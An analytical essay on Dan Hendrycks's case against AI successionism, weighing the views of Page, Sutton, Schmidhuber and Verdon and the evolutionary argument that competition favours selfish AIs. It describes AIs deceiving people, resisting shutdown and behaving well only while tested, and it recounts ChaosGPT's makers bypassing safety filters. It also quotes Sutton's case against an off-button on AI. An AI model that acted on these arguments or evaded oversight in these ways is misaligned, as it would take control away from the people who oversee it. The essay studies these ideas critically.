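# Dan Hendrycks's case against letting AI replace humanity

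## The people who accept AI as humanity's successor, and what they said

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Since that year, Hendrycks has also argued against people in technology who expect AI to replace humanity and who accept or welcome that. Some of them are among the most accomplished people in the field.

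AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the latest version of Hendrycks's case, defines successionism as the belief that AIs should replace humans. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and without restrictions. Its best-known online movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want fast, unregulated AI because it will cure diseases, but want humans to stay in charge, while someone else might want humanity to hand over to machines in a thousand years, after long preparation. Hendrycks has tended to conflate the two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines accelerationism by speed and opposition to restrictions, but illustrates it with remarks by Larry Page, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton that are mostly about who inherits the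 future and hardly at all about how fast to build AI. The 2026 essay classifies the views more clearly, treating accelerationists, who want to maximize intelligence, complexity and energy use, as one kind of successionist, and utilitarians, who want to maximize wellbeing, as another.

### Larry Page, at second hand

Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most powerful of the people Hendrycks criticizes, and his views are the worst documented. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite *Life 3.0*, in which the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument between Page and Elon Musk. According to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page made a "passionate" case that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". He argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let them loose and let the best minds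 win.

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the same book for Page's charge that keeping humans in control of AIs is "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favor of one's own species. International Business Times' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, relaying a New York Times report, places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, at a Napa Valley resort in 2015. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider version in which Musk's answer began "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The New York Times also reported that Page expected humans to eventually merge with intelligent machines. The Slashdot excerpt dates the conversation to 2017, but that is the year Tegmark's book came out, and the accounts probably describe the same argument.

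So we know Page's view only through other people, one of whom was his opponent that night. The retellings have also become more extreme. In Tegmark's account, Page called digital life a desirable next step and human control of it speciesist. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* says Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The 2026 essay says he argued to Musk "that AIs should replace humans". Wanting the best minds to win doesn't go as far as wanting humans gone, especially since Page expected humans and AIs to merge.

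### Richard Sutton's case for succession

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards, and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In a 2015 talk quoted in Jacobin, he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life."

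Hendrycks and his co-authors also quote a September 2022 tweet in which Sutton described an achievement "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". In the tweet as their bibliography reproduces it, Sutton praises an intellectual feat of science, engineering and the humanities and says nothing about who should hold power afterwards, although the phrase sounds sinister next to the other quotations. The 2023 talks are much better evidence of his views on succession.

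Richard Sutton's own list of talks, reproduced in the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, includes one at the Upper Bound conference on May 26, one in Toronto on June 21, and a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 7. In the May talk, which the same post reviews, he said people fear AI because strong tribes have often enslaved or slaughtered weak ones, and they expect the pattern to repeat between machines and humans. Sutton rejected their conclusion that they must control AI for humanity's exclusive benefit.

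His reasons are clearest in the Toronto talk, which Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reported for the University of Toronto institute that hosted it. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. It is arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones, and unclear who would have the authority to set an AI's goals.
2. Humans with different goals manage to live together by reconciling their values imperfectly. AI agents could have similar freedom without conflict necessarily following. (Sutton made exceptions: a self-driving car should stay a tool.)
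3. Keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. AIs held in an inferior position might also assert their place as our "successors" anyway.
4. People will inevitably use technology to augment themselves, so the question of how much freedom to give enhanced beings is already a live one.
5. Humans are not the final beings in existence, and what AIs achieve extends the progress of our own civilization. People should therefore welcome the change and not resist it.

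Sixteen days later in Shanghai, Sutton said that succession to AI "is inevitable", that AIs "could displace us from existence", and that "we should not resist succession".

The first three steps argue for coexistence. In Toronto the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas remarked that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, adding that he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. But if AIs might displace humans from existence, the comparison with neighbors who get along despite their differences no longer applies, because those neighbors both survive. The conclusion therefore depends on the fifth step, which assumes that intelligence and civilization are what matter and that they would survive in another form. Sutton told Jacobin's reporter as much: "Biological extinction, that's not the point", since the "light of humanity"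 could go on "without meat humans". Someone who thinks that the particular people matter, or that a machine civilization would not be a continuation of ours, can accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion.

Sutton's Toronto argument offers little support for the claim that AI succession is inevitable. He gave more in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The blog post *the bitter lesson and the era of experience* summarizes his argument in four premises: humanity has no unified way to stop AI development, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they will then probably build superintelligence, and the most intelligent systems will naturally gain influence. The first premise is about politics, which can change. Even if all four hold, they show only that machines will have a great deal of influence, which is compatible with humans still being around.

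### Complexity and thermodynamics: Schmidhuber and Verdon

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2012), a German computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, predicted in his TEDxLausanne talk *When creative machines overtake man* that 40,000 years of history dominated by *Homo sapiens* were approaching their end. Romero (2023), in *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, quotes his closing advice to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone" on the universe's path toward greater complexity, and to be content with that. Hendrycks and his co-authors quote him from a 2020 documentary, in which he said that in the long run humans "will not remain the crown of creation", and that this is fine because there is beauty in being part of a grander scheme.

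Schmidhuber has given two reasons for expecting this. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he wrote that ambitious AIs will go where the energy is, since space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he argued that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because once somebody publishes a working recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give it many different goals, some of them at odds with human ones. A person could share that second prediction and be appalled by the result, but Schmidhuber is not. He said in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that people "should be delighted to be part of such a gigantic process".

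He does not, however, expect a massacre. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he predicted that superintelligent AIs would mostly take an interest in one another, much as people are not very interested in ants, and pointed out that being smarter than ants does not lead people to kill them all. Ants still weigh about as much as humanity does. (The comparison is less soothing than he intends, since people destroy anthills whenever they want the ground.)

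Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted online as Beff Jezos, helped write one of e/acc's founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), in July 2022. The text starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and to preserve and copy itself. From this, Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, and intelligence as a faster version of it because intelligence finds patterns that lead to resources. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence. They recommend that e/acc speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

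The authors argue against regulation on similar grounds. They cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they state as a rule that the rate of change of a population's average fitness is proportional to its variance in fitness. They argue that top-down control suppresses variance and so slows adaptation. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Most free energy lies outside the solar system, they say, and consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach it. They tell readers not to worry that the successors might be "zombies", clever but with no inner life, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They don't demonstrate this, and if they are wrong, the process they want to hasten could fill the galaxy with machinery that experiences nothing.

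In a sentence the 2026 essay quotes, Verdon says that *if* one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe, staying anchored to the human form is "counter-productive". The main reason the *Notes* give for seeking that increase is the thermodynamic tendency itself. Hendrycks's disagreement with this school is about whether a tendency can give anyone a reason to help it along.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

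The quotations contain a forecast that AIs will succeed humans, advice not to resist, and the value judgments that succession would be good and that human extinction would be acceptable. None of these implies the next. Something inevitable can still be bad, resistance can be pointless even when the outcome is unwelcome, and a person can welcome machines that run the galaxy while insisting that humans keep the Earth.

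| | It will happen | People should not resist | It would be good | Human extinction would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page (as reported) | Calls it the "natural" next step | Yes | Yes | Only in later retellings |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a condition |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Thinks control will fail; counsels contentment | Yes | Does not say so; expects AIs mostly to ignore humans |
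| Verdon | Thinks physics favors it | Yes, and wants to hasten it | Yes | Does not say so; no loyalty to biology |

Sutton is the only one whose own words support the last column, and his remark was conditional. As quoted in the 2026 essay, he said extinction "would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he did not say that they are. The essay also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, to support its general statement that accelerationists are willing to accept human extinction. Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals believe that AI will be fitter for survival and that humanity should embrace this and go extinct. The essay gives no basis for the figure.

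Hendrycks accepts something close to the forecast. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will by default favor selfish AIs and could make humanity lose control of its future, and it proposes ways to counteract this. He disagrees with these men about the other three columns.

### Torres's objection to the word

The philosopher Émile Torres, whose criticism of longtermism the 2026 essay quotes approvingly, thinks the label "AI successionism" does harm. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, published in October, Torres (2026) criticized recent articles by the statistician Olle Häggström and by Sigal Samuel of Vox. Torres thinks readers who learn about successionists will assume they are the only people in Silicon Valley whose plans would end the human species. According to Torres, many others there reject rule by autonomous AIs, which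 Torres likens to an invasive species let loose on an island, but want to take over themselves after merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both camps pro-extinctionist and sees their disagreement as a dispute within pro-extinctionism.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that humans must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that proposes to preserve his brain for digitizing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. Torres bases the charge on a prediction that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and in the way, so even those who hope for coexistence will get replacement.

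That may be right, but it attributes a value judgment to people based on a forecast they don't share. People can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear, and Torres acknowledges this by distinguishing a "coexistence view" from a "replacement view". The objection to the label still holds. If successionism means that *AIs* should replace humans, the definition excludes a plan for uploaded billionaires to replace them, though the result could be much the same for everyone else. Hendrycks's own targets don't all fit neatly on one side of Torres's distinction either. Page reportedly expected a merger, and the successors in Sutton's later interview include humans augmented by AI. Of the four, only Verdon drew the line himself, by contrasting e/acc's indifference to biology with transhumanism.

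## Why Hendrycks says evolution is no guide to what is good

In his 2023 paper on natural selection, Hendrycks starts from the prediction that competition will, by default, produce AIs that outcompete people. Page or Schmidhuber could have made the same prediction. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers may succeed in building altruistic AIs, but those will lose ground to selfish ones.

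### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection doesn't need DNA. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which it will occur in any population:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which it built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product.

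Hendrycks thinks AIs meet the conditions just as easily. There will be many different AIs, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and because a group of varied systems usually makes fewer errors than a single one. Later AIs retain traits of earlier ones when developers fine-tune an older model or when one AI imitates another. This happens even when a company trains a model from scratch, because it reuses the architectures and datasets that worked before. And people adopt some AIs much more widely than others. Hendrycks expects selection to be strong, because companies and militaries compete hard and because many generations of AIs could pass within one human generation.

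In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a May 2023 TIME essay, Hendrycks gives social media as an existing example. Platforms keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hook users and drop the ones that don't, so the most addictive algorithms survive.

### How a small advantage grows

Hendrycks backs up the three conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. A standard form is:

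Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

z is how much of the trait an individual has and z̄ is the population's average, so Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round of copying. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more copies. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, a biology paper, calls this term the change due to selection. The last term, E(w Δz), is the average difference in the trait between copies and their originals, with more weight on originals that leave more copies. It covers whatever alters the trait during copying, and biologists call it transmission. Hendrycks can apply the equation to software because nothing in it refers to genes.

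Suppose two types of AI, A and B, are equally common. Each A leaves 1.2 copies per round and each B leaves 1.0. Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B, so z̄ is A's share of the population, 0.5. The average copying rate is 1.1, which gives A a relative fitness of about 1.09 and B one of about 0.91. The covariance between relative fitness and z is 0.045. If the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero, and A's share rises from 50% to about 55%. After ten rounds there are 6.2 copies of A for every copy of B, and A makes up 86% of the population.

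The calculation is the same whether A is the type that resists shutdown or the type that follows instructions. Transmission could also cancel A's advantage. If developers removed the trait from one in every twelve new copies of A, turning them into B, A's share would stay at 50%. If they converted more than one in six, A would eventually die out. *Price's equation made clear* points out that the equation doesn't determine in advance whether selection or transmission matters more. Hendrycks therefore needs separate arguments that selfishness helps an AI spread and that people won't correct it fast enough.

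### Why competition would favor selfish AIs

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

Hendrycks expects something similar among AIs. An AI with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will generally do better. Owners will be slower to switch off an AI that their daily operations depend on than one that is easy to switch off. An AI can also spread by only seeming useful, and training may encourage this, since developers reward answers that people *think* are right.

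Competition also pushes people to supervise AI less. In the TIME essay, Hendrycks imagines a CEO whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails. The CEO then gives it access to the whole inbox, and later to bank accounts, because businesses that restrict their AIs are falling behind.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless counts as selfish, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the same of one that helps people develop smarter but less interpretable AIs. The definition would also cover the power loom. Predicting that AIs will be selfish in this sense is fairly safe. The prediction that they will deceive people and seize power is much more alarming, and it depends on whether AIs in practice behave as they do in the examples about law-breaking and shutdown.

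Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks examines the main ways it does so to see whether any would protect humans. One is reciprocity, in which animals help others that may return the favor, or help to earn a good reputation. Either way, the helper must eventually gain something. Hendrycks thinks people will have little to offer AIs that outperform them at everything, and he notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens.

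Natural selection can also favor altruism between relatives. A gazelle that shrieks when it sees a lion endangers itself but may save relatives that carry many of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors such a sacrifice when r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. (The paper has the inequality backwards, but its reasoning follows the standard rule.) Hendrycks takes r between humans and AIs to be so small that selection would favor hardly any sacrifice. We are far more closely related to cows, he says, and we would not like AIs to treat us the way we treat cows. AIs would be close kin to one another, so kin selection would make them favor their own kind. This is less obvious for AIs that learn from human writing, because they carry a good deal of human information, though sharing much of our DNA with cows hasn't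 made us treat them well.

Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of cheats, but a mixed group of humans and AIs would beat a group of AIs only if the humans added something. Hendrycks also calls it folly to bet humanity's future on AIs reasoning their way to kindness. That would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

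### Why winning doesn't make something good

Hendrycks agrees with Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton that selection may favor AIs, but he rejects the idea that people should therefore welcome the result. In his reply to them, he writes that many such thinkers seem to be "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". The Price equation illustrates the difference, since fitness counts copies and no term stands for happiness or justice.

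His first examples are human. Evolution left people with an appetite for sugar and fat that makes many of them obese when food is plentiful, and with a preference for kin that reinforced racism and xenophobia. Societies need strong norms to overcome these biases, just as markets need regulation to prevent fraud and monopolies. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks that whatever evolution produces is good. But a successionist can make the more modest claim that a civilization of greater minds would be good on its own merits, even though evolution has done a lot of harm.

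Hendrycks's better argument is that unchecked selection would be bad for the AIs too. Animals have evolved claws, shells and toxins in arms races that waste resources and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. Generosity is hard to sustain because selfish individuals exploit altruists and then outbreed them. AIs under the same pressures could end up in perpetual conflict, which would make them suffer if they can. Some might also be able to edit their own values, and those that chose to care only about spreading would outcompete those that still cared about beauty or pleasure. Eventually the successors would have no values left that their human admirers could share.

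Hendrycks's reply works best against Verdon, whom the paper doesn't mention, because Verdon tells people to speed up a process on the grounds that physics favors it. It also applies to Schmidhuber, who finds comfort in the universe's path toward complexity. It is weaker against Sutton. The paper came out in March 2023, before his talks on succession that year, and quotes only the tweet. Sutton's later claim that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical doesn't depend on evolution.

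### A few galaxies a year

Hendrycks also argues that his opponents should slow down even if they are right to want to fill the universe with intelligence. Delay would leave fewer galaxies to colonize, because the expansion of the universe carries some out of reach every year. He estimates the loss at "a few colonized galaxies per year" at the very worst, and calls it negligible compared with the chance that haste ruins everything.

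He gives no total, but if, for illustration, 4 billion galaxies are within reach and 4 slip away each year, a ten-year delay would put 40 galaxies out of reach, or one in 100 million. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies, the delay is worth it as long as it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one in 100 million.

That is a very low bar, but the argument assumes that delay lowers the risk at all. It probably does if people use the time to solve safety problems and careless developers slow down along with careful ones. If only the careful ones stop, delay could make things worse.

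Waiting also has dangers. Suppose that each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that nuclear war or an engineered plague ends civilization, and that advanced AI would remove this danger. Ten years of waiting would then carry about a one in 1,000 chance of losing everything, an expected loss 100,000 times greater than the loss in galaxies. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the risk from AI is large enough. A ten-year delay that cut that risk by one percentage point would gain ten times what it lost.

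The argument also assumes that a successionist would count the bad outcome as a loss. If AIs killed everyone and then settled all 4 billion galaxies, Hendrycks would call that a catastrophe, but someone who accepts human extinction as long as intelligence carries on might say that nothing important was lost. That person would worry only about disasters that left no successors, or left successors that felt nothing or never stopped fighting. Hendrycks's point about conflict among AIs therefore gives successionists a reason to go slowly that fits their own values. It won't persuade anyone who judges the future by how much energy machines capture, since machines at war might capture a great deal.

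### Blind selection or breeding?

Critics have mostly attacked Hendrycks's prediction that selection will make AIs selfish. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, but Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments. Some of these relied on odd anecdotes, such as one about a Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine because people gave it a steak for each child it rescued.

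Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will, at least for a while, spread the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to assume that people can give AIs incentives for good work, as in the contracts economists study between an employer and an agent. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them. Cowen also reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how well validated a model should be before a well-known figure announces a number like that.

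In the worked case, Cowen was asking why one type of AI would get 1.2 copies and the other 1.0. Hendrycks revised the paper that July but did not add a model that explains the difference. The revision does suggest a partial answer to Cowen's point about pleasing people: an AI can please them by flattering them or hiding its mistakes. He would still need a model of how often that works better than being honestly useful.

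The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. They accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions. But dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing those that attack people or preventing them from breeding. They think *blind* selection, where nobody chooses, is what tends to produce selfishness. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AIs are still domesticated. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection in its typical form works through small inherited changes.

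Hendrycks anticipates the objection in an appendix. People choose AIs under pressure, he says, so they choose what keeps them competitive rather than what is safest. A lab that breeds selfishness out of its AIs may end up with a weaker product, and its rivals may not do the same. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that tests can't weed out an AI that is clever enough to recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

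Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That's true, but a trait can start by accident. If a few AIs pick up a slight tendency to mislead, and tests catch only the clumsy ones, the better liars will spread. Another part of Boudry and Friederich's reply is harder to answer. They argue that this would count as natural selection only if the tendency built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

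Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, as has nuclear power. Hendrycks also praises aviation, where US commercial fatalities fell by 95% in two decades, but he uses it to argue for regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. Still, they say, people can guide selection without understanding how AI works, just as breeders worked for centuries without knowing what genes were. But those breeders also produced some poisonous potatoes, and even a domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill.

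Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) says that reading Hendrycks made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich now worries less about them but still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels have since drawn a similar distinction. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI is further from escaping human control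 than they suggest.

### Remedies, and whether competition wears them down

Hendrycks's remedies are mostly ways of breeding AIs more carefully, and he lists "domestication" in his lecture slides as part of the evolutionary view. He proposes better training objectives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and tools for inspecting the inside of a model. He also suggests a "Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that would stop any one AI from dominating. He wants governments to regulate AI, fund safety research and cooperate to reduce the pressure to race. He would withhold rights from AIs for several decades and avoid building ones that can suffer. He thinks each measure has weaknesses and that people should use many at once. If these measures can work, natural selection doesn't make it inevitable that AI will replace humanity.

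But he fears that competition will weaken such measures, as he thinks it has already weakened safety. His evidence is that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, while the makers of today's neural networks can't fully explain what those networks do. This loss of transparency makes selfishness harder to spot, but it isn't evidence that AIs have become more selfish.

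Boudry thinks companies face the opposite pressure. He writes that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its maker rushes to eliminate the behavior, much as a breeder deals with an aggressive dog. Some models have become so cautious that consumers complain they are boring.

But companies can only correct behavior that somebody notices, and deception is hard to spot. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AIs already show signs of deceiving and manipulating people, though their programmers didn't intend it. Hendrycks's theory would require that this behavior spread because it helped the AIs get copied more, but ordinary flaws in training could explain the signs just as well.

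## Accelerationism as a danger, and how accelerationists answer

Natural selection could put AIs in charge without anyone wanting it. In their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about people who might want it. They discuss accelerationism in a chapter on malicious use, alongside bioterrorism and propaganda.

### Does accelerationism count as malicious use?

The chapter opens with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with a poisonous chemical on the Tokyo subway in 1995 because it wanted to bring about the end of the world. The chapter later lists people who might deliberately release AI agents that nobody controls, including psychopaths, workers who resent losing their livelihoods to automation, and people so attached to their chatbots that they demand autonomy for them.

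They write that accelerationism could pose "a unique threat" of this kind. They call the sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders, and say some of these people are intentionally racing to build AIs smarter than humans. As evidence, they cite remarks by Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton, which show that eminent people hold such views, but not how many others do.

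Accepting that AIs will eventually succeed humans is very different from intending harm. Aum's members meant to kill the people on those trains, while someone who is content to see machines run the world one day may never do anything about it. But the chapter also argues that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In its example, a research team publishes a biology model to save lives and so helps somebody else make a weapon. Recklessness describes accelerationists better than malice does. A developer who thinks that restraining AI is unjust, or that safety rules hold up progress, has less reason to check a system carefully before releasing it.

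The paper also points out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one to cause a disaster. Suppose 1,000 people could release a dangerous agent, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one would do it that year is about 63%. So an ideology could be dangerous even if nearly all its followers were harmless, as long as it made a few people with access slightly more likely to act.

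But the paper offers no evidence that accelerationist beliefs have this effect. Its only example of someone setting an AI against humanity is ChaosGPT, which it doesn't link to accelerationism. ChaosGPT was an open-source project that appeared a month after GPT-4. Its makers bypassed the model's safety filters and told it to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AIs and posted some tweets, but got no further.

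The chapter's remedies don't suit accelerationists very well either. It recommends that AI providers screen their customers and restrict access to dangerous capabilities, which would help against a cult but do nothing about a founder or chief scientist who already has the model. The measures proposed elsewhere for the AI race, such as safety regulation and international coordination, suit people who are racing better.

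### The charge that might makes right

When Hendrycks restated his case in AI Frontiers in September 2026, he said less about rogue agents and more about values. He argues that accelerationists want people to surrender to "fitness-maximization", or even speed it up. Utilitarians at least want the future to contain wellbeing, whereas accelerationists, as he describes them, side with whatever wins. He calls this in many ways a "might makes right" ideology. David A. Price made the same accusation in his 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on "Cheerful Apocalyptics", which Slashdot excerpted.

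The accusation best fits Verdon's appeal to physics. Page wanted the best minds to win, and the accusation also fits him if he meant that winning would prove them the best.

It doesn't fit Sutton as well. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that succession could have good or bad outcomes. If winning were enough to make an outcome right, there could be no bad ones. His conditional acceptance of human extinction also depended on what would be best for the universe, which is a different standard from strength. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants AI developers to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which also implies that a successor could be powerful but unworthy. Hendrycks can fairly ask both men what makes a universe good or a successor worthy, but they have some standard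 besides power.

### Do believers inside AI companies keep quiet?

Hendrycks suspects that accelerationists who work at AI companies mostly hide their opinions because their employers fear bad publicity. His example is Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hendrycks writes in AI Frontiers that Druggan expressed accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked at xAI. Druggan attributed his departure to "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy."

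This is Druggan's own account, and Hendrycks neither quotes the posts nor gives xAI's side. If Druggan is right about the reason, employees who voice such opinions can lose their jobs, which gives others a motive to stay silent, and at least one AI company didn't want to be associated with these opinions. One case doesn't show how many people silently hold them. Hendrycks says such people may keep quiet in their work too, but he gives no example of anyone who secretly acted on the belief there.

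Journalists have found better evidence of discretion. While reporting *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel of Vox attended a successionist gathering on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI, though some may only have been curious. Samuel thinks successionism is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential.

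Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers regularly discuss such ideas at dinners and parties. Slashdot quotes him as saying that some think a "mind virus" makes people favor humans over AI. In an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, he also said that some don't want a "bio baby" because they fear becoming attached to the biological world. Lanier doesn't name these people. He thinks few actually believe that humans should get out of the way, but that those few hold very influential positions. His claim is narrower and easier to believe than the one Hendrycks and his co-authors made in 2023, when they called accelerationism alarmingly common.

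### Musk and the biological bootloader

Hendrycks has also argued against e/acc on Twitter, now X. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* recommended his posts as a "concise set of arguments". But he doesn't appear to have responded to Musk's statement on the subject, the most widely read of 2026, which came less than four weeks after the AI Frontiers essay.

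In August 2014, Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

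Torres (2026) collected some reactions to Musk's post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was talking about a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) took a milder view, reporting that Musk had reframed his old warning but still highlighted the risks of AI.

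Musk didn't say that humans should disappear, and his metaphor leaves room for them to survive, because a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job. But the metaphor gives them nothing further to do. Musk defended humanity against Page in 2015, and he once hoped that serving as a bootloader wasn't humanity's whole purpose. He now describes that role as success. His post also suggests a limit to Hendrycks's point about silence, since an owner can share with millions of people thoughts that an employee may have to keep private.

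### Sutton's answers

Sutton, Verdon and Page don't seem to have replied to Hendrycks directly. Page has not explained his reported remarks to Musk. Of the three, Sutton has given the fullest answers to critics in general.

In the Wall Street Journal essay, Sutton compared AIs to children. He said parents wouldn't want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing, yet people assume they should be able to control AIs. Price then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct, and then conditionally accepted human extinction. Slashdot's excerpt makes clear that this acceptance covers deliberate killing as well as gradual decline. Hendrycks is right to find this alarming. Sutton's comparison with children doesn't help his case much, since parents restrain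 small children and society restrains adults who become violent.

Patel pressed Sutton on the same comparison, saying that future humans could be Nazis and nobody would want to hand them power just because they were family. Sutton replied that most people already have little say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and said he would want to know what kind of change to expect.

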